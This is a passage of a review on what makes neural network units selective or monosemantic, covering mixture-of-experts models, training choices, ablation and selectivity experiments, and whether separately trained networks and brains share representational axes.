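Many large language models now use a mixture of experts, which makes layers much wider without using all their units at once. Several small MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP in a layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Yang and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to one wide MLP with every unit outside the chosen experts set to zero. Their chess models had eight experts of 2,048 units and used two at a time, so a layer had 16,384 units but at most 4,096 were active.

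The Switch Transformer, a standard mixture-of-experts design, had a coverage of 0.424, compared with 0.356 for the ordinary GELU model. Yang and colleagues' MoE-X, which uses ReLU and a router that favours experts with few active units, scored 0.428. Three designs with many tiny experts scored between 0.283 and 0.323, below the ordinary model, although their developers had hoped for more interpretable units.

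The comparison held the number of active parameters constant, but the Switch model had four times as many units in total from which to pick the best. In the width experiments, an ordinary layer with 8,192 units reached 0.53, higher than any mixture-of-experts model in this comparison. Unless other details of the set-up changed, width could explain the whole advantage.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared toy models of the same total size that compressed 100 features. The ordinary model had 20 hidden dimensions, while the others divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary model stored the most features per dimension, and superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. Features in different experts cannot interfere with each other because each expert reconstructs the input separately.

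The reduction came with a reconstruction error consistently about 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the ordinary model's, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The result is also about superposition, not individual units. Chaudhari and colleagues call features "monosemantic" when their directions do not overlap, even if those directions combine several units. Their experts have no activation function on the hidden dimensions, so when an expert has more than one dimension, nothing makes its features align with individual dimensions.

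Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied individual units in 12 trained language models. For each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and properties of computer code, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of 1 to 64 units. If a concept has its own unit, a classifier should do well using only that unit. Classifiers did better on mixture-of-experts models than on ordinary models with similar numbers of active parameters. The gap was largest for a single unit, where F1 scores on the mixture-of-experts models were often close to perfect.

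OLMoE-1B-7B's units scored higher than those of OLMo-7B, even though both models have about 7 billion parameters, so total size does not explain the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B uses only about 1 billion of its parameters for each token, while OLMo-7B uses all of them. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%. These models may differ in training data and other details, so the comparisons can't establish that routing is the cause.

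Two features of the method also favour mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert in the best layer, which again gives models with many experts more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had already done part of the classification. This filtering can also change the balance of examples. If 90% of the tokens sent to an expert have the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.95. A stricter test would use all the text and count a unit as inactive whenever the router doesn't select its expert.

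Even if units within experts are cleaner, an expert as a whole may not have a single role. Herbst and colleagues described experts in words and reported that most descriptions scored above 0.8 when a language model used them to identify text on which the expert was active. One expert, for example, closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. But Herbst and colleagues based each description on the 20 passages to which the expert contributed most, and the earlier evidence on units shows that the strongest examples can be misleading.

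In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined what leads the router to choose an expert. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted the choice of each expert, then grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single theme, its 20 features should all come from one cluster, while 20 features picked at random would span about 16.6 clusters. The experts' features spanned an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. Experts therefore have some thematic coherence but handle many apparently unrelated things.

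Lasy and colleagues suggest that routers, like units, group unrelated features because features that rarely occur together cause little interference. Training also usually penalizes uneven use of experts, which pushes text on the same subject towards different experts when a batch covers only a few subjects. Lasy and colleagues' method may exaggerate the variety within each expert, because it assigned each feature to at most one expert. Both teams studied OLMoE, and their results are compatible if an expert contains separate units for the different things it handles.

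### Older comparisons of image classifiers

Much of the evidence on depth, dropout and normalisation comes from the 2017 Network Dissection study by David Bau and colleagues, which used a low threshold for counting a unit as matching a concept. The image classifiers it covers are now mainly of historical interest.

Deeper classifiers had more units that matched a concept. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG and GoogLeNet, then AlexNet. But these networks also differ in width and design, so the ranking does not show the effect of depth alone. Width had a clearer effect. Tripling the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and removing the fully connected layers after it made the layer match many more concepts, with little change in accuracy. Widening the layer further added few new concepts. But this experiment changed two things at once, and a wider layer also has more chances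 to match each concept.

AlexNet provides only weak evidence for the common view that convolutional layers have clearer units than fully connected ones. In the study by Gale and colleagues, volunteers agreed on a common theme only slightly more often for units in the last convolutional layer than for units in the fully connected layer after it. The two layers also differ in depth, so convolution may not explain the difference. In theory, applying the same filter everywhere in an image gives individual units no special role, because the next layer could undo a rotation of the layer's activations that was the same at every position. Max pooling, which often accompanies convolution, does give individual units a special role because it keeps each unit's largest value in a small region.

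Training objectives also mattered. Networks trained with labels for scenes or objects developed more object detectors than networks trained on self-supervised tasks such as colouring black-and-white photographs, where the targets come from the unlabelled data itself. The self-supervised networks had many units for textures but few for objects. However, Radford and colleagues found a sentiment unit in a network trained only to predict the next byte of text, so selective units don't require labels. These results suggest that networks learn units for distinctions that help with their task, and colouring a photograph may depend more on texture than on what the objects are.

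Bau and colleagues also tested how dropout and batch normalisation affect AlexNet's units. Without dropout, the network had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. With batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values over a group of training examples, its units matched far fewer concepts. The researchers suggested that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network's internal representations to rotate during training. Each comparison changed only one factor, but all used AlexNet, and the proposed explanation for batch normalisation is untested.

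Evidence about adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it, is less direct. The models in *Toy Models of Superposition* became much easier to fool as superposition increased. Adversarial training might therefore reduce superposition, but this is a prediction about overlapping directions, not a measurement of how selective units are.

### Starting values and activation penalties

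Networks with the same architecture, data and performance can still have very different units. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* demonstrates this with a network that has to recover 512 sparse features after a random projection has compressed them into 64 numbers. The network had 1,024 ReLU units, twice as many as there were features. To measure how selective each unit was, Jermyn and colleagues activated one feature at a time:

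*r* = unit's largest activation for any feature / sum of its activations for all features

A unit that responds to one feature at a strength of 0.9 and to three others at 0.1 each has an *r* of 0.75. A unit counted as monosemantic only if its *r* exceeded 0.999.

Training with different learning rates gave almost identical losses but very different numbers of monosemantic units. The highest learning rate produced the most. At that rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each, and five had two. At low rates, many units responded to a large share of the features. Neither superposition theory nor the task's demands can explain this difference, because the networks had the same task, size and feature frequencies.

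Monosemantic units had moderately negative biases (the constants added to their summed inputs), which filter out weak false signals from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases at about −1. No unit fires at that level, so the network cannot learn, and they moved the biases gradually towards zero until units began to respond. They stopped this adjustment halfway through training so that the final networks minimised the ordinary loss.

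With this method, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. It also worked with GELU, as long as the starting biases were close to −1. Some mixed units remained. There were 65 when the input had 64 numbers, about 33 when it had 32, and about 130 when it had 128. Together, these units gave a rough linear estimate of the features, which the network used to adjust how much it relied on the monosemantic units.

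Compared with ordinary networks, those that started with negative biases had similar losses with 16 to 128 units, slightly higher losses with 256 to 512, and slightly lower losses when they had more units than features. Wider networks had more monosemantic units. This count supports the benefit of width more directly than coverage does, because it does not rely on picking the best unit for each feature. Monosemantic units largely disappeared when features became so common that an input contained more of them than the 64 available numbers.

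Jermyn and colleagues compared their method with a penalty on the total size of the units' activations. The best penalty produced about as many monosemantic units, but with a higher loss on the task. Too weak a penalty left units mixed, and too strong a penalty hurt performance. Penalties have been less successful elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found one hard to tune and ineffective at reducing the number of active units in their chess models. Bricken and colleagues found that forcing language models' activations to be sparse left the units polysemantic.

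Changing the initialization works less reliably on harder tasks. When the network had to compute the absolute values of the features, negative initial biases were not enough, and Jermyn and colleagues also needed a high learning rate or a slower reduction of the biases. The more monosemantic networks performed better on this task, even though they were harder to obtain.

### Training each layer separately

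Garagnani blamed backpropagation for the lack of fully selective units in standard networks. Forward-forward learning is an alternative that trains each layer separately, without passing errors back through the others. Each layer learns to respond strongly to "positive" examples and weakly to "negative" ones. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) made each example by adding the representations of two images. The example was positive if the images came from the same broad category and negative if they came from different ones. They also gave each category its own group of units.

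One study trained a three-layer module on representations from CLIP, a model that links images with text. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote one description for the 20 images that most activated each unit. GPT-5.4-mini and a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, then used captions to judge whether each image fitted the description. For 430 units, about 83% of the images fitted. Units in the first layer responded to specific things such as eggnog, and some in the third responded to backgrounds such as water.

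These results provide little evidence about forward-forward learning itself. Giving each category its own units builds in some selectivity before any learning. Tang and colleagues also chose the 430 units because the 20 images that activated each unit most strongly were similar, then judged the units on those same images. This made a high score likely, and the score does not describe the typical unit. To isolate the effect of the learning rule, they would need to train the same module with backpropagation, keep the separate groups and test randomly chosen units.

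Whole networks trained from scratch with the current version of forward-forward learning reached 75.8% classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 87.9% for backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the figures were 49.9% and 65.9%. Even if forward-forward learning produces more selective units, this version is substantially less accurate than backpropagation on these tests.

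### Strength of the evidence by factor

| Factor | Direction of effect | Networks tested | Is the evidence causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | More units with nameable strongest activations; lower coverage of chess properties | Language and chess transformers | Yes for strongest activations, with part of the gain possibly due to LayerNorm |
| ReGLU instead of GELU | More exclusive firing | One-hidden-layer networks on clustered data | Yes, on data that favour specialisation |
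| More units per layer | More monosemantic units and matched concepts | Toy models, chess transformers, AlexNet | Yes in toy models; elsewhere, more units also mean more chances of a match |
| More layers | More matched concepts | Older image classifiers | No, because width and design also differed |
| Convolutional instead of fully connected layers | Little difference | AlexNet | No, because depth also differed |
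| Mixture of experts | Less superposition; better single-unit classifiers | Toy models, language models | Yes for superposition in toy models; no for units in language models |
| Labels instead of self-supervised targets | More object detectors | Older image classifiers | Weak, because the tasks and data also differed |
| Dropout | More object detectors, fewer texture detectors | AlexNet | Yes, but in one design |
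| Batch normalisation | Fewer matched concepts | AlexNet | Yes, but in one design |
| Adversarial training | Possibly less superposition | Toy models | No direct test of units |
| Activation penalty | More monosemantic units in toy models; little success elsewhere | Toy models, chess and language transformers | Yes in toy models |
| Negative starting biases | More monosemantic units | Toy models | Yes |
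| Higher learning rate | More monosemantic units | Toy models | Yes |
| Forward-forward learning | Unknown | Small module on CLIP representations | No, because separate groups built in selectivity |

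## Whether selective units help a network perform

A network may not rely on its selective units, and even if it does, learning them may not have improved its performance. The network of Radford and colleagues, for example, has a sentiment unit but loses little accuracy without it. This result does not show whether the network would have done better or worse if it had never learned the unit. To find out, researchers have to train comparable networks whose units differ in selectivity.

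### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared selectivity with importance in three image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured selectivity with CCMAS, the index based on class averages. They measured importance by ablation, fixing a unit's activation at zero and recording how much the network's loss rose on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

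Depth may explain part of the negative correlation, because units in early layers were less selective and removing them did more damage. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, early layers accounted for most of the correlation and later layers showed none.

They also found that networks that generalise well depend less on particular units. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As they removed more units at random, these networks lost accuracy on their training images faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and correct labels, the five that generalised best also withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst. They suggested that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing units at random is more likely to remove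 something the network needs.

This second finding is about reliance on units, whether or not they are selective. Batch normalisation links reliance to selectivity, since it made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, but cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features.

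The choice of index also limits the conclusion. Gale and colleagues showed that units with a high CCMAS can be poor detectors of their class, so a weak correlation between CCMAS and importance does not show that good detectors are unimportant. However, Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also counts information a unit carries about several classes.

### Damage to particular classes

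In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied that a network can get much worse at recognising a few classes while its overall accuracy barely changes. They took an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Each class had 200 test images, so these two classes together lost 76 correct answers, about 0.1% of the 73,000 test images.

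A smaller invented case shows how both teams can be right. Suppose a network sorts images into ten equally common classes, and researchers remove one of three units:

| Unit removed | Accuracy lost in class A | Accuracy lost in each other class | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for class A | 30 points | 0 points | 3 points |
| Unselective, weaker | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Unselective, stronger | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |

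Removing the selective unit lowers overall accuracy no more than removing one of the unselective units, and less than removing the other. But it causes by far the largest loss of accuracy in any single class. In a network full of such units, selectivity would have little or no positive correlation with the loss in overall accuracy, but a strong one with the largest loss in any class. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their networks.

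For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some loss is likely by chance when picking out the worst-hit of 365 classes, so the researchers repeated the test with random directions in activation space. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a unit. The damage also matched what the units responded to. A simple classifier correctly predicted the worst-hit class 39% of the time from a unit's overlap with labelled visual concepts.

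Not every unit specialises. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes some units that matter for most classes, some for only a few and some for none. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing units for particular concepts reduced a language model's ability to produce knowledge about those concepts.

These results are good evidence that trained networks rely on specialised units, but they do not show that a network has to work this way. Zhou and colleagues also trained the same AlexNet with batch normalisation. It was about as accurate, but removing single units did less damage to particular classes. Ablation can also miss a unit's role if other units duplicate it, as may have happened in Bowers and colleagues' word-recall network.

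### Training for or against class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided these limits by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss of convolutional image classifiers:

loss = classification loss − *α* × mean selectivity

The mean selectivity is the average CCMAS of the units in each convolutional layer, averaged again over the layers. A negative *α* discourages class selectivity and a positive *α* encourages it. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting. This table shows results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

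| *α* | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from *α* = 0 |
| +5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy by two points, while even the smallest increase in selectivity tested lowered accuracy. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by 60% had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by 95% lowered accuracy by about two points.

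A network might avoid the penalty by encoding class information in combinations of units instead of individual units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations that were most selective for classes. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So in most layers, the networks had not simply moved their selectivity from individual units to combinations.

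This is strong causal evidence that small image classifiers do not need much class selectivity and that forcing more of it on them does harm. It says less about interpretable units, because the index does not measure how many meanings a unit has. Suppose a data set has 200 classes and three units respond as follows, each at full strength to some classes and not at all to the rest:

- A unit for lipsticks and wild boars responds to 2 classes and scores 0.99.
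- A unit for wheels responds to 20 classes and scores 0.83.
- A unit for horizontal edges responds to all 200 classes and scores 0.

The mixed unit has the highest score, although the other two each have one clear meaning. To raise the wheel unit's score, training would have to make it favour buses over cars and bicycles, which would spoil a useful shared feature. This could explain why encouraging class selectivity was so harmful. The penalty would discourage the wheel unit but not the edge unit. Leavitt and Morcos distinguish class selectivity from selectivity for edge orientation. They cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units with strong orientation selectivity did more damage than removing those with weak orientation selectivity.

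The units were also far from being class detectors to begin with. A score of 0.35 means that a unit's average response to other classes is 48% of its response to the class that activates it most, and a score of 0.22 means 64%. The experiment therefore mostly compared broadly tuned units with even more broadly tuned ones.

### Training towards another network's axes

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked whether some choices of axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 networks of two convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, adding a loss term that pushed one layer of each network either towards or away from the axes of the corresponding layer in a reference network.

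For every layer Srivastava and colleagues tested, the networks pushed towards the reference axes classified images more accurately than those pushed away, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Each comparison involved 20 networks, and every difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001). The researchers conclude that privileged axes make the task easier for networks with nonlinear activation functions.

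The result fits that conclusion but has other possible explanations. The nine comparisons used 20 networks each, which accounts for all 180, so apparently no group was trained without an alignment term. The gap could mean that alignment helps performance, that pushing networks away from the reference harms it, or both. The alignment measure also depended on the layer's overall representation, so networks pushed towards the reference may have benefited from copying its features, regardless of whether those features lined up with individual units. Training networks to match a randomly rotated copy of the reference would separate the effect of copying features from the effect of aligning them with units.

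*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why axes might matter. It measures a task's difficulty by the number of axes in a layer on which the activation function must have a real effect for the network to succeed. Suppose a task requires all of them, and two networks have the same representations, up to a linear transformation, in two successive layers. The networks must then also share axes in the earlier layer, because different axes would lead to a different representation after the next activation function. Each shared axis could still have more than one meaning.

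### Language models with fewer or more monosemantic units

Research on language models has produced apparently opposite advice. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic units. They had noticed that removing a unit that responds to French raised the loss on French text less in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights than in one with 70 million. But the larger model might have more such units.

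To discourage monosemantic units during training, they scored each activation *z* by its squared distance from the unit's mean, divided by the unit's variance:

*φ* = (*z* − mean)² / variance

This score detects rare, strong activations, whatever their meaning. If a unit is 1 for a proportion *p* of inputs and 0 otherwise, its score when active is (1 − *p*)/*p*. A unit active for 1% of inputs therefore scores 99 when active, whether those inputs are all about one topic or are spread across ten unrelated ones.

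Discouraging the highest-scoring activations while fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, raised its average on a set of language tasks from 79.6 to 80.2. In a check on an image model, the method lowered activation scores by an average of only 0.013% per update. A cruder version raised activation scores in the same check but still brought BERT's task average to 79.8, so part of the gain may come from disturbing the network during training, as dropout does.

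The same group later applied the idea to training from scratch in *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025). They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights for a tenth of the usual number of steps, with a penalty on the highest 2% of scores in two middle layers. Accuracy on three question sets rose by an average of about 2% relative to ordinary training. Some of these gains mean little. On one set of mostly four-option science questions, the largest model scored 23.0% with the penalty and 22.5% without it, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

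The penalty also acted on the residual stream (the output of whole transformer blocks), not on MLP units. Adam and normalisation can cause extreme values in the residual stream, so suppressing these values does not necessarily change how many meanings any unit has.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the link with size. They estimated monosemanticity from the units' incoming weights and biases, and found no consistent trend. Pythia-410M scored higher than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B scored lower than Pythia-1.4B. They argued that developers should encourage monosemanticity. When training models to give preferred answers, they added a term that makes activation vectors for different inputs less similar. On prompts about toxicity, the share of acceptable responses, as judged by GPT-3.5, rose from 44% to 56% for Llama-2-7B but only from 56%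 to 57% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

This is evidence that less similar representations can help with preference training, but similarity is a poor measure of monosemanticity. Yan and colleagues used the cosine similarity between activation vectors, which does not change when the vectors are rotated together. Suppose two inputs produce the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each unit responds to one input. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their similarity is still zero, but both units now respond to both inputs.

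The two lines of work conflict less than their advice suggests, because one suppressed rare activations and the other made representations less alike. Neither directly tested whether language models perform better with more monosemantic units.

The effect of selectivity may also depend on how many training labels are correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared ordinary image features with features trained to be non-negative, each of which responded mostly to one class. They trained simple classifiers on both, using 100 ImageNet classes. With correct labels, accuracy was 66.8% for the ordinary features and 66.7% for the selective ones. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4% for the ordinary features and 48.1% for the selective ones.

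An analysis of a toy model suggests that whether selective features help depends on label noise. A mixed feature such as *x*₁ − *x*₂ carries information about two properties, which helps when labels are correct, but its advantage shrinks as labels become noisier. When at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, a feature that carries only *x*₁ separates the classes at least as well.

These image results differ from those of Leavitt and Morcos, who found that more class selectivity was harmful, possibly because Zhang and colleagues constrained only the final features, whereas Leavitt and Morcos usually applied their term to every convolutional layer. But Leavitt and Morcos got broadly similar results when they restricted the term to the last three layers, so how each method encourages selectivity probably matters too.

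Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat by training small added modules, with or without ReLU functions that made the modules' activations sparse. The sparse version classified the sentiment of film reviews more accurately (94.8% against 92.8%) and had a lower average score for harmful responses (3.5 against 7.9). When the task was following general instructions, the harm scores were almost equal. The team measured how sparse the added modules were, but not whether the model's units had fewer meanings.

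## Whether separately trained networks and brains share the same axes

If a task favours certain axes, as the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues suggests, networks trained on it separately should arrive at similar axes. Researchers can check this by comparing the units of one network with those of another, without deciding what any unit means.

### Matching units under rotation

To test whether two systems share the same axes, researchers give both the same inputs, such as a set of photographs, and record each unit's response profile, the list of its activations across those inputs. They then pair each unit with the unit in the other system whose profile is most similar, and average the correlations between the paired units. The order of the units doesn't matter, so unit 5 in one network can match unit 812 in another.

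The researchers then rotate one system's activation vectors and match the units again. A rotation keeps the distance between the activation vectors for any two inputs the same, so any measure based only on these distances does not change. The matches should get worse if the two systems share axes, and stay about as good if the original axes are arbitrary.

Suppose two networks each have one unit for brightness and one for size, and these properties vary independently and by equal amounts. The average correlation between each unit and its partner in the other network is 1. Rotating one network by 45 degrees turns its units into equal mixtures of brightness and size, and the average correlation falls to 0.71. With 1,000 independent units per network, a random rotation would lower the average to about 0.11.

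The size of the drop depends on how varied the units are, as well as on how closely the axes agree. If one strong signal dominated every unit in both networks, most rotated axes would still follow that signal and the matches would hardly change.

The calculation uses no human labels, so if two networks each had a unit for both lipsticks and wild boars, those units would match perfectly. The rotation experiment with Network Dissection counted matches with named concepts. Both experiments can show that axes are special, but only the rotation experiment tests whether people can interpret them.

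### Vision, hearing and sensory cortex

Khosla and Williams (2023) introduced this form of the test in *Soft Matching Distance* to compare networks of different sizes. Pairing each unit with its best partner can give misleading results. Suppose network X has three units, network Y has three completely different ones, and network Z has copies of all six. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect partner in Z, so X and Y both look identical to Z, although they have nothing in common with each other. Khosla and Williams gave all the units in a network equal weight and let each unit divide its weight among several partners. With this method, X and Y each score 0.5 against Z, because each lacks good partners for half of Z's units.

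They applied the method to convolutional image classifiers. Two copies of ResNet20 that started from different random weights matched best with their original axes, and the match worsened steadily as they rotated the axes of one copy. The same happened when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, a different design, and when they compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The pattern appeared in both early and late layers.

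These networks began with unrelated random weights, so something in the training must have led them to similar axes. Khosla and Williams suggest that ReLU is responsible. They did not vary the activation function, but Bird's comparison of ordinary and rotation-symmetric ones supports their explanation.

Khosla and Williams add that they cannot identify a meaning for most hidden units, even though networks need these units to perform well. Their results therefore concern many units that a person could not label.

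They also compared image classifiers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. fMRI measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. A standard method, which predicts each voxel from a weighted sum of a network's units, ranked the networks and brain regions in much the same way throughout. Unit matching distinguished between them, and convolutional networks resembled the ventral visual stream, the pathway that supports object recognition, more closely than transformers did.

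Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extended the work to several brain systems and to networks for images and sound in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025; full study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). They found consistent axes between people, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense.

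Some axes in the visual cortex correspond to faces, places or food, which are biologically important to people. Such importance is not necessary for these axes to form, since image classifiers also develop class-selective units, as Srivastava and colleagues point out. Khosla and colleagues propose more general benefits. In their analyses, the shared axes allowed fewer neurons to be active, reduced the wiring that later stages need, and improved generalisation under constraints like those on real brains.

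### Language models

Language models are a harder case, because researchers mostly study directions in the residual stream, where no activation function acts. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the residual streams of 12 models with up to 3 billion weights, from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Pythia and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

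They ran 627 sentences through each model and averaged the stream over each sentence's tokens. They left out the first token because its vector was often much longer than the others, which inflated the results. They chose each coordinate's partner using one set of sentences and measured the correlation on another, so that chance resemblances would not count. They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M that started from a different random seed.

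The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, and it was higher with the original axes in all 12 comparisons. The two Pythia models matched best, at 0.30, but rotation reduced their match by about as much as it did for the other pairs, so the shared axes do not depend on a shared design.

The advantage is consistent but very small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variance in the partner's activation, and 0.25 to about 6%. An average gap of this size could come from a slight preference on every coordinate or a strong one on a few. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same reference model. Such a weak preference is compatible with the apparently random rotations between models that *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports.

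#### Brain responses and linguistic features

de Varda and colleagues next replaced the second model with fMRI data from nine people who had read the sentences in two experiments. For each person, they used the 273 voxels in the brain's language regions with the most repeatable responses, and matched each voxel to one coordinate of the model. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. All 12 models showed the drop both times.

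These correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. When people read the same sentences in two sessions, the responses of even the selected voxels had an average correlation of only 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. This noise limits how well any unit can match a voxel, but it affects the original and rotated axes alike.

To test whether the axes had meaning, they replaced the brain data with linguistic features. Some were yes-or-no labels, such as whether a made-up word had the right ending. Others were people's ratings of words, such as how strongly each word relates to sight or taste. The table shows how much better the original axes matched these features than random axes did, and how well the best rotation could match them.

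| Feature | Gain over random axes | Models with a gain | Correlation for the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences (12 tests) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars being insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings for six kinds of perception | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Ratings for pleasantness, arousal and control | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

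The original axes matched every set of features better than random axes on average, but much worse than the best rotation. For a single feature, the best rotation points one axis along the direction that predicts the feature most accurately. The large gap therefore means that the models represent these features along directions that mostly do not align with individual coordinates.

The gap was smaller for the brain data. With all the language voxels, the original axes scored about a third of the way from the random score to the best one in both experiments. The researchers call these axes "partially canonical", meaning that they match other systems better than arbitrary axes would, but not as well as the best possible axes.

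A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic features at once did almost as well as separate rotations for each set. The test involved only 23 labels and ratings, far fewer than the 768 or more dimensions in each stream, so it does not show that a model could give every feature its own axis. That would be impossible for a model that stores more features than it has dimensions.

Even so, the original axes affect how easily the features can be read. De Varda and colleagues trained linear classifiers and regressions to predict the features from the stream. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates with the original axes than after random rotations. They suggest that relying on fewer coordinates reduces interference between features, but they did not test this.

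#### How the preference develops

Shared axes could come from the architecture alone. To test this, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points during training. The pairs came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and the two models in each pair differed in random seed and data order.

Before training, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the advantage had grown to 0.014, and it had increased in all five model sizes. Most of the growth came after about step 30,000 of 143,000. In the four larger sizes, the overall match between models peaked by around step 2,000 and then fell, so the advantage was not just a by-product of the models becoming more alike.

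Learning therefore accounts for most of the preference. The Adam optimizer is one possible source. De Varda and colleagues also suggest that a stream coordinate may receive most of its input from a few MLP units. If separately trained models learn similar MLP units, the coordinate could inherit their response profiles. Researchers could test this by checking whether the best-matched coordinates receive most of their input from the best-matched MLP units.

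#### Why language might differ from vision

In convolutional networks and sensory cortex, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation than they do in language models. de Varda and colleagues tentatively attribute this difference to the demands of language. The same hidden state must carry information about word endings, grammar, meaning and the wider discourse. Giving each of these its own coordinates would reduce interference but leave less room for everything else, so training may produce more mixing. They note that the brain's language regions also seem to mix functions, since the same regions respond to both word meanings and sentence structure.

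However, the networks in this comparison differ in architecture as well as subject matter. The convolutional networks apply an activation function to each unit, while the language results come from a residual stream that has none. Vision transformers help to separate these two differences. According to *Contravariance Theory*, the vision transformer results in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) were negative, and the tests used coordinates from the residual stream or from the token that summarises the image.

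Those models process images, so language cannot explain why they lack clear preferred axes. The choice to test the residual stream is a more likely reason, at least in part. Applying the rotation test to the MLP units of both language and vision transformers would show whether the two still differ.

### Units that recur as models grow

Dravid and colleagues examined MLP units directly, looking for "Rosetta Neurons", units whose activation patterns recur in separately trained models. Two units count as a match only if each is the other's most similar unit in the opposite model. If unit 12 in model A is closest to unit 40 in model B, but unit 40 is closer to some other unit in A, the pair does not count.

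For language, they compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with 100 million to 30 billion weights, on about 10 million tokens of text. For vision, they paired image generators with models that analyse images, with up to 5 billion weights, on 50,000 generated pictures. In each case they compared models of roughly equal size and counted the matches.

The number of matches followed a power law:

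number of recurring units = *c* × (total number of units)^*α*

The exponent *α* was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision. If it were 1, the share of recurring units would stay constant as models grew. At 0.5 to 0.7, a model with ten times as many units has only about three to five times as many recurring ones. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million units. Over that 50-fold increase, the number of recurring units would grow 7- to 15-fold, and their share would fall to between 14% and 31% of its starting value.

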